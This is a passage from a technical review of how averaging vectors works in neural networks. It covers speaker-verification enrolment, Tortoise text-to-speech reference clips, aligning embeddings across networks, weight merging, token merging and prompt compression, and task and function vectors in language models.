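The formula predicts the two middle values almost exactly. Like the noise formula, it has one part that shrinks in proportion to 1/n and one that stays constant. We would expect this match if the recordings differ mainly by noise, but it doesn't prove that they do, because an error rate is not a variance. By this estimate, the error rate would still be about 1% even with an unlimited number of enrolment recordings.

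Some of the remaining error must come from the test recording, because the system has only one and can't average it. Bousquet and Rouvier tested a single encoder on another dataset and sorted the recordings into ten equal groups by an estimate of how reliable each recording's vector was. The error rate was 1.27% when both the enrolment and test recordings were in the most reliable group, but at least 6% when the test recording was in the least reliable group, even if the enrolment recording was in the most reliable one.

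Averaging also compares well with other simple ways of combining recordings. On a set of Chinese recordings, *The SJTU X-LANCE Lab System for CNSRC 2022* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports error rates of 6.59% for averaging vectors, 6.76% for averaging scores and 7.09% for joining the recordings into one before encoding. *Joint Speaker Encoder and Neural Back-end Model* (2022) also found averaging better than joining for every encoder it tested. An encoder trained on short clips may handle several short recordings better than one long one. The encoder in *Beijing ZKJ-NPU Speaker Verification System for VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge 2021* (2021) was trained on three-second clips, so the system cut each test recording into three-second pieces and averaged their vectors.

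More elaborate methods of using several embeddings can do better than a plain average. *Joint Speaker Encoder and Neural Back-end Model* got its best results from a trained attention network that combines the enrolment vectors. *Probabilistic Back-ends for Online Speaker Recognition and Clustering* (2023) reports that averaging beat a full probabilistic treatment of several recordings for an older type of speaker vector, but that the probabilistic method works better for current ones. More recordings don't always help the elaborate methods, however. In *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026), a network processed the reference and test recordings together, and its performance did not improve steadily as the number of references grew.

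Training on averages can even hurt performance. *Parameter-Free Attentive Scoring for Speaker Verification* (2022) found that averaging the enrolment vectors worked reasonably well whether or not the system had trained on averages, but that training on averages made the system noticeably worse at handling speakers with a single enrolment recording.

### Reference clips in text-to-speech

Tortoise, a text-to-speech program by the independent researcher James Betker, imitates a voice from a few short clips. The *TorToiSe Architectural Design Doc* (2022) describes two rounds of averaging. An encoder turns each clip into a sequence of vectors and averages them, and the program then averages the results for all the clips, so a short clip counts as much as a long one. Unlike the systems above, Tortoise passes the average vector to a deep nonlinear network, a transformer with 30 layers that also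 receives the text and generates a compressed form of the speech. A second network, which has its own encoder for the clips, turns this into sound.

Tortoise was trained to use averaged encodings. Betker explains in an appendix to *Better speech synthesis through scaling* (2023) that the transformer received the average of two encodings for every training example. The encoder was trained together with the transformer, so it could learn to produce vectors that average well.

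The program's guide, *TorToiSe*, goes beyond this training in two ways. It recommends at least three clips of about ten seconds each and says more are better, although Betker tried no more than five and gives no measurements. It also suggests combining clips of two people, which produces a voice that sounds like an average of the two. This second use is closer to untrained averaging, because each average in training used clips of only one speaker.

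This is weak evidence that Tortoise's latent space is linear. Tortoise can also generate a convincing new voice from a random vector, so the model seems to turn many different vectors into plausible voices. To show that a blend lies between two voices, we would have to measure properties such as pitch and speaking rate for both speakers and the blend.

*RSE-TTS* (2026), which represents a voice by eight vectors, measures the effect of using a longer reference recording rather than more clips. For 30 speakers, it compares the generated speech with another real recording of the same person. The similarity score rose from 0.378 with 3 seconds of reference audio to 0.448 with 6, 0.518 with 12 and 0.569 with 24. All 30 speakers' scores were higher with the longest reference than with the shortest. The encoder received the whole recording at once, so the gain could come from sounds that were missing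 from the shorter excerpts as well as from reduced noise.

A single vector can be enough to reproduce a recognizable voice. The *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026) compares a speaker vector of 192 numbers with the much more detailed encoded audio of a reference clip. Speech generated from the vector was more similar to the speaker's voice, while the encoded audio also transferred the clip's speech rhythm and recording conditions.

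### Vectors from separately trained networks

Averaging the embeddings of different networks fails without preparation, even though their errors should be more independent than those of one network on several crops. Suppose one network encodes cats as (1, 0) and dogs as (0, 1), while another encodes cats as (0, 1) and dogs as (1, 0). Both separate the animals perfectly, but the average of their embeddings is (0.5, 0.5) for every cat and every dog.

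Networks trained from different random weights can store the same property in different positions of the embedding vector. Ordinary ensembles avoid this problem by averaging predictions, because the labels give each output the same meaning in every network. Ashukha and colleagues point out that the positions in an embedding have no such shared meaning.

Separately trained networks often arrange the same inputs in similar ways. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, trained a small autoencoder several times on handwritten digits. The latent spaces looked different but were roughly rotated or mirrored copies of one another.

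One remedy is to estimate the rotation. We run the same inputs through both networks, collect their vectors as the rows of two tables X and Y, and find the rotation or reflection R that minimizes ‖XR − Y‖². In the example with cats and dogs, R swaps the two numbers. The two vectors for each input are then close together, and we can average them. The 2020 paper *Word Embeddings*, which found that averages of unit vectors are too short, combined its two models this way.

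Relative representations avoid the need for a map. Moschella and colleagues choose a set of reference inputs a₁ to aₘ, called anchors, and replace the embedding e(x) of each input with its similarities to the anchors:

r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₘ))).

Rotating, mirroring or uniformly stretching a latent space doesn't change these cosines, so two networks whose latent spaces differ only in these ways give the same r(x). The first number in r(x) is always the similarity to the first anchor.

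Moschella and colleagues tested this on word2vec and FastText, two sets of word vectors trained on different texts. A word's two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.01 before conversion with 300 anchor words and 0.86 after. For most words, the closest converted vector in the other set belonged to the same word.

Real networks often differ by more than a rotation. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, trained a classifier on the relative representations from one network and then gave it those from another. With the original method, this cost a lot of accuracy. They improved it by replacing the cosine with

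s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ),

where x and a are now embeddings, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the network's embeddings. If a second network's embeddings are Mx + b for some invertible matrix M, their covariance matrix is MΣMᵀ, and M and b cancel from the formula. The score therefore stays the same if we shift a latent space or stretch it unevenly, which would change the cosines.

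The second improvement makes each new anchor a weighted average of embedded examples, with the same weights in every network. Any linear map between two networks takes an average in one to the corresponding average in the other, so the anchors still match. Averaging also reduces the effect of single examples' peculiarities. The table shows F1 scores, which measure classification accuracy and have a maximum of 100.

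| Encoder | Classifier trained on | Encoder with its own classifier | Original method | Improved method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | Convolutional network | 90.3 | 71.1 | 88.1 |
| Convolutional network | Larger vision transformer | 81.6 | 53.1 | 78.3 |
| French language model | German language model | 93.8 | 67.4 | 92.2 |

Both groups tested whether one network's reader could use another network's vectors, but they did not test whether averaging the vectors improves accuracy. The improved method scored well, which suggests that the converted vectors are similar enough to average. Whether averaging them is worthwhile then depends on how much the networks' errors differ.

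### Averaging the weights of related networks

We can sometimes also average the networks themselves, by averaging each weight with the corresponding weight in the other networks. The result is a single network, so running it takes no more computation than running one of the originals. Some of Millidge's evidence concerned this linearity in the weights.

Averaging the weights of separately trained networks usually fails. For example, a very small network might multiply its input by a weight a and then by a second weight b. Two such networks, one with a = b = 1 and the other with a = b = −1, both return their input unchanged. Averaging their weights gives a network with a = b = 0, which returns zero for every input.

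Averaging weights can work for networks fine-tuned from the same starting point, because each neuron begins with the same role in all of them. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, with a = b = 1. If fine-tuning changes a to 1.2 in one copy and b to 1.2 in another, each copy multiplies its input by 1.2. The network with averaged weights has a = b = 1.1 and multiplies its input by 1.21, which is almost the same.

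The earlier formula for the curvature error also describes the general case if we replace latent vectors with weights. Let h(x; θ) be one number in the latent vector of input x in a network with weights θ, and let θ₁ to θₙ be the weights of n fine-tuned copies, with average θ̄. Then

h(x; θ̄) − average of h(x; θᵢ) ≈ −½tr(HΣ),

where H now describes how h curves as the weights change, and Σ describes how far the copies' weights have spread. If fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, or mainly in directions with little curvature, the merged network's features approximate the average of the original networks' features. A linear reader then gives nearly the same output as it would for the averaged features, without having to run every network.

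*Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google embedding model for text, images, audio and video that uses both kinds of averaging. The model averages its token vectors to produce one embedding for the whole input. Its developers also averaged the model's weights over several fine-tuning runs to improve generalization across the different types of input. They experimented with averaging different stages of one run, averaging separate runs, and counting some runs more than others.

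## Averaging neighbouring tokens to shorten the input

A transformer's attention step compares tokens with one another, so doubling the length of an input roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Engineers can shorten the input by replacing groups of neighbouring tokens with their averages. The tokens in a group usually have different contents, unlike several crops of one photograph, and their average typically goes into a deep nonlinear network instead of a dot product. How well averaging works depends mostly on how similar the merged tokens are and how much of the system has learned to process averages.

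### Merging similar patches in a finished image model

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a token. *Token Merging* (2022), by researchers at Georgia Tech and Meta, introduced a way to merge tokens inside such a network without further training. In every layer, between the attention step and the feed-forward block, the method removes a fixed number r of tokens:

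1. It deals the tokens alternately into two sets, A and B.
2. It links each token in A to the most similar token in B, using the cosine similarity of their attention keys.
3. It keeps the r strongest links and averages the tokens they connect.
4. It puts the two sets back together.

A token that already stands for three patches counts three times as much in the average as a token that stands for one.

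With r = 8, a network with 24 layers merges away 192 of an image's 196 patches. This raised the speed of one large model from 93 to 183 images per second and lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 85.96% to 84.25%. The researchers also tried removing the same number of tokens from this model in other ways.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reduction | 85.96% |
| Average of similar tokens, weighted by size | 84.25% |
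| Plain average of similar tokens | 83.57% |
| Larger of the two numbers in each position | 83.50% |
| Keeping one of the similar tokens | 81.01% |
| Averages of k-means clusters | 80.29% |
| Deleting random tokens | 79.22% |

Choosing similar tokens matters a great deal. K-means clustering also averages tokens, but a cluster can grow to any size and include dissimilar tokens, and the result was hardly better than deleting tokens at random. The merged tokens were not exact duplicates, or keeping one of them would have worked as well as averaging them. The weighted average avoided about two thirds of the loss from keeping only one, so it must preserve some of what distinguishes the tokens. This is only weak evidence of linearity, because taking the larger number in each position, which is a nonlinear operation, did almost as well as the plain average.

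The loss of accuracy also depends on the model and the image size. At double speed, smaller models lost 4 to 5 percentage points. A large model lost 2 points on images 224 pixels wide and 0.7 points on images 384 pixels wide, and two models for images of more than 500 pixels lost 0.3. The researchers attribute the smaller loss in large models to their depth, since features change more gradually over many layers and each merge disturbs them less. Video contains even more repetition than still images. On a standard set of short clips, merging made a large model 2.2 times as fast and lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points. In a version trained with merging, a moving ball became a single token across several frames.

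### What attention loses when two keys become one

Averaging keys introduces an error in the attention step. If a query and a key have a dot product, or score, of a, the key's token contributes its value vector with a weight proportional to eᵃ. Suppose two keys have scores of 2 and 0 for the same query. Their average has a score of exactly 1, because the dot product is linear. But the exponential is not linear, so the merged key has a weight of only e ≈ 2.72, while the separate keys have a total weight of e² + 1 ≈ 8.39.

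*Token Merging* partly corrects this by adding log s to the score of a token that stands for s patches. Since e^(a + log s) = s·eᵃ, the merged key counts twice, with a weight of 2e = 5.44, which is still 35% too low. If the only other token has a score of 1, the pair should receive 76% of the attention, but it receives 67% with the correction and 50% without it.

For any two scores a and b, the corrected weight is the following share of the true one:

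2e^((a+b)/2)/(eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1/cosh((a − b)/2).

A merged pair keeps its full weight only if the two scores are equal. It keeps 99.5% of the weight if the scores differ by 0.2, and 27% if they differ by 4. This loss is the curvature error of the exponential function. Because the exponential always curves upwards, merging never gives a pair too much weight.

Merging also prevents a query from weighting the two value vectors differently. With scores of 2 and 0, one vector would supply 88% of the pair's contribution and the other 12% without merging, but their average contains half of each.

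If the two keys are identical, however, the merge is exact for every query, even if the values differ. Both tokens then have the same weight w, and

w·v₁ + w·v₂ = 2w·(v₁ + v₂)/2.

This may help explain why choosing tokens by their keys gave higher accuracy (84.25%) than choosing them by their full latent vectors (83.70%). The researchers themselves suggest that the full vectors may contain insignificant noise, while the keys already summarize each token for comparison.

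The size correction does not help every model. It raised the accuracy of a network trained on labelled images from 82.15% to 83.51%, but lowered that of a masked autoencoder from 84.25% to 83.84%. A masked autoencoder learns from images with many patches removed, which probably makes it less sensitive to missing weight.

### Merging in early layers and in language models

Later work on vision transformers found that merging tokens in the first layers works poorly. Heo, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Training-Free Acceleration of ViTs with Delayed Spatial Merging*, traced the problem to attention patterns that start to converge only after the first blocks. Their method therefore delays merging, and processes up to 1.6 times as many images per second with negligible loss of accuracy.

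Huang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *ToSA* that tokens in a network's early layers contain too little visual information for their similarity to show reliably which ones to merge. For example, a white patch on a nearby cup can look just like a white patch on a distant wall. Their method adds spatial information from a depth image, which records how far each point is from the camera. It did better than earlier merging methods on several tests of answering questions about images and physical surroundings.

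A language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with the length of the text. Merging neighbouring entries would shrink the cache, but according to *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (Li, McLeish and colleagues, 2026), most methods choose entries to delete instead, and others train the model to merge or thin out its own cache.

Averages can still be useful in an unchanged language model if they are used only to select which tokens the model attends to. In *Long-Context Modeling with Dynamic Hierarchical Sparse Attention for Memory-Constrained LLM Inference*, Xiong, Zou and colleagues (2026) divide a text into chunks of varying length and average the queries and keys in each chunk. They use the dot products of these averages to determine which chunks are relevant to each other. The model then applies ordinary attention to the original keys in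 the selected chunks, so the averages don't replace any tokens. Only a small network that finds the chunk boundaries needs training. With an eighth of the tokens selected, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 31.8 on a collection of long-text tasks, compared with 32.7 for full attention.

As with Cao and colleagues' crops and descriptions, the dot product of two averages equals the average score over all pairs. But an average can hide one important token among many irrelevant ones. If one key has a score of 8 and the others have 0, the average is 2 in a chunk of four tokens and 0.5 in a chunk of sixteen. Xiong and colleagues multiply each average by the square root of the number of tokens in the chunk, which gives 4 and 2 instead. The same factor restores the length of an average of perpendicular vectors. This scaling overcorrects when the keys have much in common. If every key has a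 score of 1, the two chunks get 2 and 4, although their tokens are equally relevant.

### Training a language model to read averages

Petrov, Sandler and colleagues (2025), in *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting*, replaced the tokens of a text with averages in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters. The model first processes the text as usual. Their method, AVGPOOL, then averages the model's activations over each group of two, five or ten successive tokens, and the model answers a question using only these averages. The averaging has no trainable parts, but they fine-tuned the whole model on each dataset.

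AVGPOOL was meant as a simple baseline to compare with gist tokens, an earlier learned compression method. Gist tokens are extra tokens placed after the text. They can attend to the text, but the question and answer can attend only to the gist tokens, so training should teach the model to store whatever it needs in them. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers, as judged by another language model, when one vector replaces five tokens.

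| Dataset | Average length of text (tokens) | Full text | Averages | Gist tokens | No text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca+ | 20 | 38.0% | 40.0% | 36.6% | 93.6% |
| SQuAD | 163 | 5.6% | 10.4% | 24.6% | 73.2% |
| DROP | 305 | 19.8% | 35.6% | 54.4% | 68.4% |
| RACE | 350 | 8.8% | 14.6% | 30.0% | 36.6% |
| NarrativeQA | 732 | 10.4% | 16.0% | 39.4% | 83.2% |
| FairytaleQA | 3,475 | 28.2% | 47.6% | 73.4% | 73.6% |

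Averaging had roughly half the error rate of gist tokens on SQuAD, RACE and NarrativeQA. Gist tokens did better only on Alpaca+, a set of short instructions. Petrov and colleagues suggest this is because some are so short that averaging reduces them to a single vector. On FairytaleQA, which has the longest texts, averaging clearly beat gist tokens but still lost much of the information. When each average covered 50 tokens, the error rate was 73.2%, about the same as with no text.

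Averages are not especially good summaries, as the last row shows. They do better than gist tokens partly because gist tokens do badly, even with one for every token of text. In that case the model only has to copy each vector, but it still got 35.6% of the answers on RACE wrong, almost as many as without the text.

Petrov and colleagues identified several reasons. A gist token passes on information one layer later than the model expects, and the same weights have to learn both compression and question answering. The attention step also has difficulty singling out a few positions in a long text. Suppose the token to be copied has a score 5 points above all the others. In a text of L tokens, it receives a share of

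1/(1 + (L − 1)e⁻⁵)

of the attention, which is 60% for 100 tokens but only 4% for 3,500. A larger lead would solve the problem, but Petrov and colleagues proved that the possible lead shrinks as texts get longer if the weights and inputs have a limited size. The vectors that mark positions have to crowd closer together, so neighbouring positions get similar scores. They also trained a single transformer layer to compute averages of groups of vectors. It often succeeded when all inputs had the same length, but failed when lengths varied, unless a mask restricted each output to its own group.

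Their improved method, GistPool, spreads the gist tokens through the text, lets each one attend only to nearby tokens, uses separate weights for compression and removes the one-layer delay. With ten tokens per vector, its error rate was 13.6% on SQuAD, compared with 17.6% for plain averaging, and 16.4% on NarrativeQA, compared with 25.8%. A learned summary can therefore do better than an average when the design makes averaging easy to learn.

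Replacing pairs of tokens with their averages raised the error rate more for the larger model, Gemma 2 9B. Its error rate on DROP rose from 12.2% to 29.6%, or 17 points, compared with 10 for the smaller model. It also rose more than the smaller model's on RACE and FairytaleQA. This agrees with Janiak and colleagues' suggestion that more capable models distinguish more finely between similar inputs. But Petrov and colleagues used the same training settings for both models, and these may have suited the smaller one better.

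### Training the encoder as well

The encoder can also learn to produce vectors that remain useful when averaged. Feldman and Artzi (2025), in *No Mean Feat*, start with two copies of a language model, one as encoder and one as decoder. The encoder turns a text into one vector per token and averages each block of consecutive vectors. A learned matrix then transforms the averages, which replace the text in the decoder's input. Both copies learn to reproduce the answers of a teacher, a version of the same model that receives the full text.

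Feldman and Artzi tested this on six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and six reading-comprehension datasets. Their main measure is F1, which reflects the overlap between the words of the given and correct answers. Some questions are answerable without the text, and some models are better readers than others, so they also calculate a normalized score:

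(F1 with compressed text − F1 without text)/(F1 with full text − F1 without text).

For example, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had an F1 of 74.3 with the full text, 23.1 without it and 63.9 with averages of 16 tokens, so the averages preserved 80% of the benefit of having the text. The table gives this model's normalized scores for averages and for compression tokens, which work much like gist tokens.

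| Tokens per vector | Compression tokens, one-way attention | Compression tokens, two-way attention | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86% | 90% | 95% |
| 16 | 65% | 73% | 80% |
| 128 | 48% | 47% | 48% |

Averages were best for all six models with 4 tokens per vector and for five of the six with 16, but their lead largely disappeared at 128. When Feldman and Artzi trained a single system for all ratios, two-way compression tokens did better than averages at 128 in five of the six models. The researchers suggest that compression tokens can adjust to the number of vectors available, while the encoder has to produce the same token vectors whether 4 or 128 of them will be averaged.

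Larger models also lost less performance in this experiment. With 16 tokens per average, the normalized score was 68% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 80% for the largest. Petrov and colleagues found the opposite, so a larger model's greater sensitivity to averages may not matter if its encoder can adapt.

In an ordinary language model, attention runs one way, from each token to the tokens before it. Feldman and Artzi removed this restriction from the encoder before averaging, so that every token's vector could reflect the whole text. They conclude that two-way attention is critical for good compression. Allowing it only among compression tokens raised F1 by up to 11 points. But the comparison between averages and one-way compression tokens changes both the direction of attention and the method of compression.

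Li and colleagues varied them separately and came to a different conclusion about attention. They trained many small compression systems from scratch, and one-way encoders consistently predicted text better than two-way ones. Tests on larger systems confirmed this. But they found that the encoder needs to process text well beyond the block it is averaging. Results improved greatly when it processed 256 tokens at a time instead of only the 16 in one block, and a little more with 1,024.

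They also compared averaging with concatenation, which joins the 16 vectors of a block into one long vector that a trained network then reduces to the normal size. Concatenation keeps what averaging discards, but it predicted text no better overall. In their larger systems, it was slightly better with 4 tokens per vector and slightly worse with 16. When the encoder can adapt, it apparently learns to produce vectors that can be averaged while losing little that the decoder needs.

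The final systems combine a 0.6-billion-parameter encoder with a 4-billion-parameter decoder, and each was trained on nearly 400 billion tokens. One of them can compress its own reasoning while solving a mathematics problem, turning each completed stretch of 512 tokens into 32 vectors. Its accuracy on 5,000 problems was 90.5% with this compression and 92.5% without it.

A plain average can also serve as a starting point for a learned encoder. In *Compressing Sequences in the Latent Embedding Space*, Xu, Harvill and colleagues (2026) merge the input embeddings of successive tokens by adding a learned correction to their average. The correction depends on the order of the tokens, which the average does not preserve. It starts close to zero, and training converged much faster this way than from a random start. With four tokens merged into one, a small Qwen model correctly answered 98.5% of questions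 about the structure of a tree diagram, compared with almost 100% for the full input. A question could be about any two points in the diagram, so the model could not ignore most of the text.

### Pooled image features

Whether an average keeps enough information also depends on the task. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (Calvo-González, Saied and Fleuret, 2026) starts with an unchanged image encoder that produces a grid of 256 vectors per picture. It replaces each square block of 4 or 16 vectors with one, either by averaging them or by applying a learned linear map. The map is trained together with a decoder that reconstructs the picture.

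The table compares the results on three tasks. Reconstruction error measures how much the restored pictures differ statistically from the originals, so lower is better. The segmentation score measures how accurately a trained network marks out the objects in a picture.

| Vectors | Classification accuracy | Reconstruction error | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 85.3% | 0.32 | 46.9 |
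| Averages of 4 | 85.3% | 0.65 | 42.6 |
| Learned map, 4 to 1 | 83.5% | 0.36 | 39.4 |
| Averages of 16 | 85.3% | 1.81 | 36.8 |
| Learned map, 16 to 1 | 80.8% | 0.41 | 38.6 |

Averaging equal-sized blocks doesn't lower classification accuracy in this test because the classifier always receives the average of the whole grid, and the average of the block averages is the same vector. The learned map did worse than even random linear maps, which reached 84.6% for blocks of 4 and 84.2% for blocks of 16. Learning to restore pictures had evidently favoured details that are of little use for recognizing what the pictures show.

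Neighbouring vectors differ at edges and in fine textures, and averaging removes these differences, which reconstruction needs. The loss cannot be mainly a curvature error, because the decoder was trained on averages and could learn any way of decoding them. The same averages from the same encoder can therefore work very well or poorly, depending on whether the task needs what the vectors in a block share or how they differ.

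### Redundancy, adaptation and linearity

Feldman and Artzi ran an experiment that helps separate the possible reasons why averaging works. Using Gemma 2 2B, they trained only one half of their system at a time, or removed the encoder and averaged the decoder's own input embeddings. The model's F1 score was 72.0 with the full text and 21.6 without it.

| Training | 4 tokens per average | 16 | 128 |
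|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | 68.1 | 61.0 | 43.7 |
| Encoder only | 64.9 | 57.0 | 39.8 |
| Decoder only | 57.4 | 44.1 | 34.8 |
| Decoder only, no encoder | 58.7 | 44.9 | 34.1 |

Training the encoder mattered much more than training the decoder. Without that training, the encoder's vectors were no more useful after averaging than simple input embeddings, so there is no sign that a language model's later layers naturally produce vectors suited to averaging. This comparison may slightly understate how useful those vectors are, because the encoder was originally trained with one-way attention and probably ran with two-way attention here.

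The decoder did surprisingly well with averages of raw input embeddings. Averages of four embeddings preserved about 74% of the benefit of the full text, and averages of sixteen preserved about 46%. The earlier calculation for word vectors helps explain this, since an average of a few nearly perpendicular vectors still identifies each of them. A trained decoder can learn to pick them out without responding linearly to their average.

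A frozen decoder also did well when the encoder had been trained to supply it, losing only 3 to 4 points. But the encoder can learn to produce whatever vectors the decoder can handle, and these may be quite unlike ordinary ones, so the result may not mean that ordinary language models can read averages. In *Frozen LLMs are Native Decoders for High-Norm Semantic Vectors*, Zeng and Tan (2026) trained encoders to compress text for a frozen language model. The resulting vectors were about a hundred times as long as the model's normal input embeddings, and the model could not decode them without this extra length. Plain averaging, by contrast, shortens vectors.

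Zeng and Tan's result does not explain why longer vectors help, but a possible reason is that each layer adds to the vector in the residual stream, which turns a long vector less than a short one. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but a vector of length 100 by only about 0.6 degrees. A very long vector could therefore keep its compressed content nearly intact through many layers. If so, the frozen model succeeds because its layers hardly alter the vector, not because they process averages linearly.

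Li and colleagues, however, found in early experiments that systems with a frozen or only lightly adapted decoder performed substantially worse than fully trained ones. They wanted a system that could handle many kinds of text and tasks, while Feldman and Artzi tested only reading comprehension.

A model's ability to read averages may also be specific to the datasets it was trained on. Petrov and colleagues trained Gemma on averages from three datasets and tested it on a fourth. On RACE, with five tokens per average, the error rate was 37.4%, compared with 14.6% after training on RACE itself and 36.6% for a model trained on RACE without the texts. If a model could read averages because it was approximately linear in general, it should not need new training for every dataset. But the datasets also require different kinds of answers, and without a comparable test on full texts we can't tell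 how much of the increase in error comes from the averages.

Even when the merged tokens are similar, training the model with merging can make a large difference. *Token Merging* applied its method to a small model that classifies sounds. Doubling the speed lowered the model's score from 47.3 to 43.1 when it had not trained with merging, but only from 46.4 to 46.0 when it had.

These experiments give little evidence that transformers are linear enough to process averages of arbitrary neighbouring tokens. Training-free merging works in image models mainly because many patches are nearly redundant, so their averages stay close to vectors the network already handles well. Neighbouring tokens differ more in language models, where the good results come after training and most of the improvement comes from the encoder. Linearity still helps in a narrower way, because attention combines value vectors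 linearly once its weights are fixed, and an average of a few distinct vectors still contains all of them.

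## Compressing a whole prompt into one weighted sum

A short prompt can sometimes fit into a single latent vector, even though the language model was not trained for this. Researchers take the vector from one run of the model and insert it in a second run that lacks the prompt. If the model still performs the prompt's task, the vector must contain the information needed for it. The earliest experiments copied one latent vector, and later ones averaged vectors over many prompts or added up the vectors of a prompt's tokens.

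### Task vectors

Given the text "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model continues with "Yellow". Inferring a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) asked whether the model condenses the examples into one vector before applying them. They ended the prompt with a different query, such as "Plum →", and copied the last arrow's latent vector from a middle layer. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the arrow's vector at the same layer with the copy, which they called a task vector.

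Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, this preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models had with the examples. Without examples or a task vector, accuracy was only 10% to 20%. The inserted vector could also override examples of another task. When the prompt showed verbs changing from present to past tense but the vector came from examples such as "go → going", the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

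### Averaging over many prompts

A task vector comes from one prompt, so it may also contain traces of its examples and the irrelevant query. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) reduced these traces by averaging over many prompts for the same task. At first they averaged the last token's whole latent vector and added the result to the model's vector for a new query.

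A more selective average worked much better. A transformer's attention step consists of several attention heads, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. To find the heads that matter, Todd and colleagues shuffled the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer showed any rule. They then replaced one head's output at a time with its average over intact prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the most effective heads (10 out of 448 in the language model GPT-J). The table shows GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks, counting only queries that it could answer when given ten proper examples.

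| Added to the model | No examples | Examples with shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5% | 39.1% |
| Average latent vector | 9.5% | 79.5% |
| Function vector | 57.5% | 90.8% |

The average latent vector evidently contained the task, because it helped a lot when the prompt included shuffled examples. It also contained everything else the prompts had in common, which may be why it helped so little without those examples.

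As in a difference of means, averaging cancels what varies between prompts, such as the example words. But Todd and colleagues subtracted nothing, so a function vector can also contain other things the prompts share. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) showed that these include the prompts' format. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, function vectors for seven different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same type of question. Vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions.

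The format also affected what the model wrote. Opiełka and colleagues used prompts that mixed antonyms with translations into French, and tried to make the model give the antonym of "salty". A function vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French examples instead made the beginnings of French antonyms more likely, and one from multiple-choice examples raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Averaging more prompts of the same format can't solve this problem, but choosing different heads can at least partly solve it. Vectors built from heads that respond similarly to a concept in every format raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three cases, although their effects were generally weaker than those of function vectors.

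The average can also be stable and still represent the wrong task. *The Imposters Among Us*, a LessWrong post, extracted function vectors for moving forward by a given number of months. When the examples used only the months from September to December, 95% of the model's answers with the vector were months next to the one in the query, whatever the intended number. Vectors from separate halves of the prompts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, so more averaging would not have helped. The vectors still raised average accuracy from 8% to 26%, because a neighbouring month is sometimes the right answer. This was a small study of one model and one kind of task.

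### How the examples combine

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested whether the function vector of a single prompt is a sum of contributions from its examples. They isolated each example's contribution vᵢ by preventing the last token from attending to the other examples, and then fitted

v ≈ w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ,

where v is the function vector of the full prompt. One set of weights had to fit many prompts. The average cosine similarity between the fitted and actual vectors was at least 0.925, and the fitted vectors were nearly as effective when inserted into the model.

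Some of this additivity is built in, because attention heads output weighted sums. The new finding is that nearly the same weights work for many prompts. But the weights still depend on the kind of prompt. The example "cut → cut" is ambiguous because it fits both copying and the past tense, while "go → went" fits only the past tense. In prompts that mixed the two kinds, the unambiguous examples received 32% of the attention when the model processed each example separately, and 61% when it could use earlier examples while processing later ones. Wang and colleagues note that their results don't rule out nonlinear processing in the layers that use the function vector.

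Combining several examples into one vector also limits what the model can do with it. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, proposed that a task vector works like a single example formed by blending the original ones. In their simplified transformer, a blended example with input x and output y leads to the prediction

y(x·q)

for a query q. Whatever the query is, the prediction is a multiple of y. Such a model can't swap upper and lower case, because the vectors for "a" and "A" would both have to lie along y. This is possible only if they are equal or exactly opposite.

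Llama 7B behaved as predicted. With ten examples in the prompt, it changed lower case to upper case, upper case to lower case, or each letter to its opposite case with 100% accuracy. With a task vector instead of the examples, it scored 91% and 99% on the one-way tasks but 55% on the two-way task, where it usually produced the right letter but in a random case. Task vectors still worked well for copying letters (98%) and fairly well for antonyms (73%, compared with 83% with examples). The theory allows both exceptions if antonyms have roughly opposite vectors.

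Using several task vectors helped a little. When prompts for two-way tasks also contained four ordinary examples, a larger Llama model scored 67.2% without task vectors, 70.4% with one, and 72.5% with a different one at every arrow. The 2026 version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* no longer calls its proposal the "linear combination" conjecture, and describes task vectors more generally as representative examples distilled from the originals.

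### From examples to instructions

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extended function vectors from worked examples to other prompts, including written instructions. In *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, Saglam, Hu and colleagues combined attention heads in a weighted sum and learned the weights by gradient descent. In *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026) also used a learned weighted sum, but of the latent vectors of an instruction's tokens.

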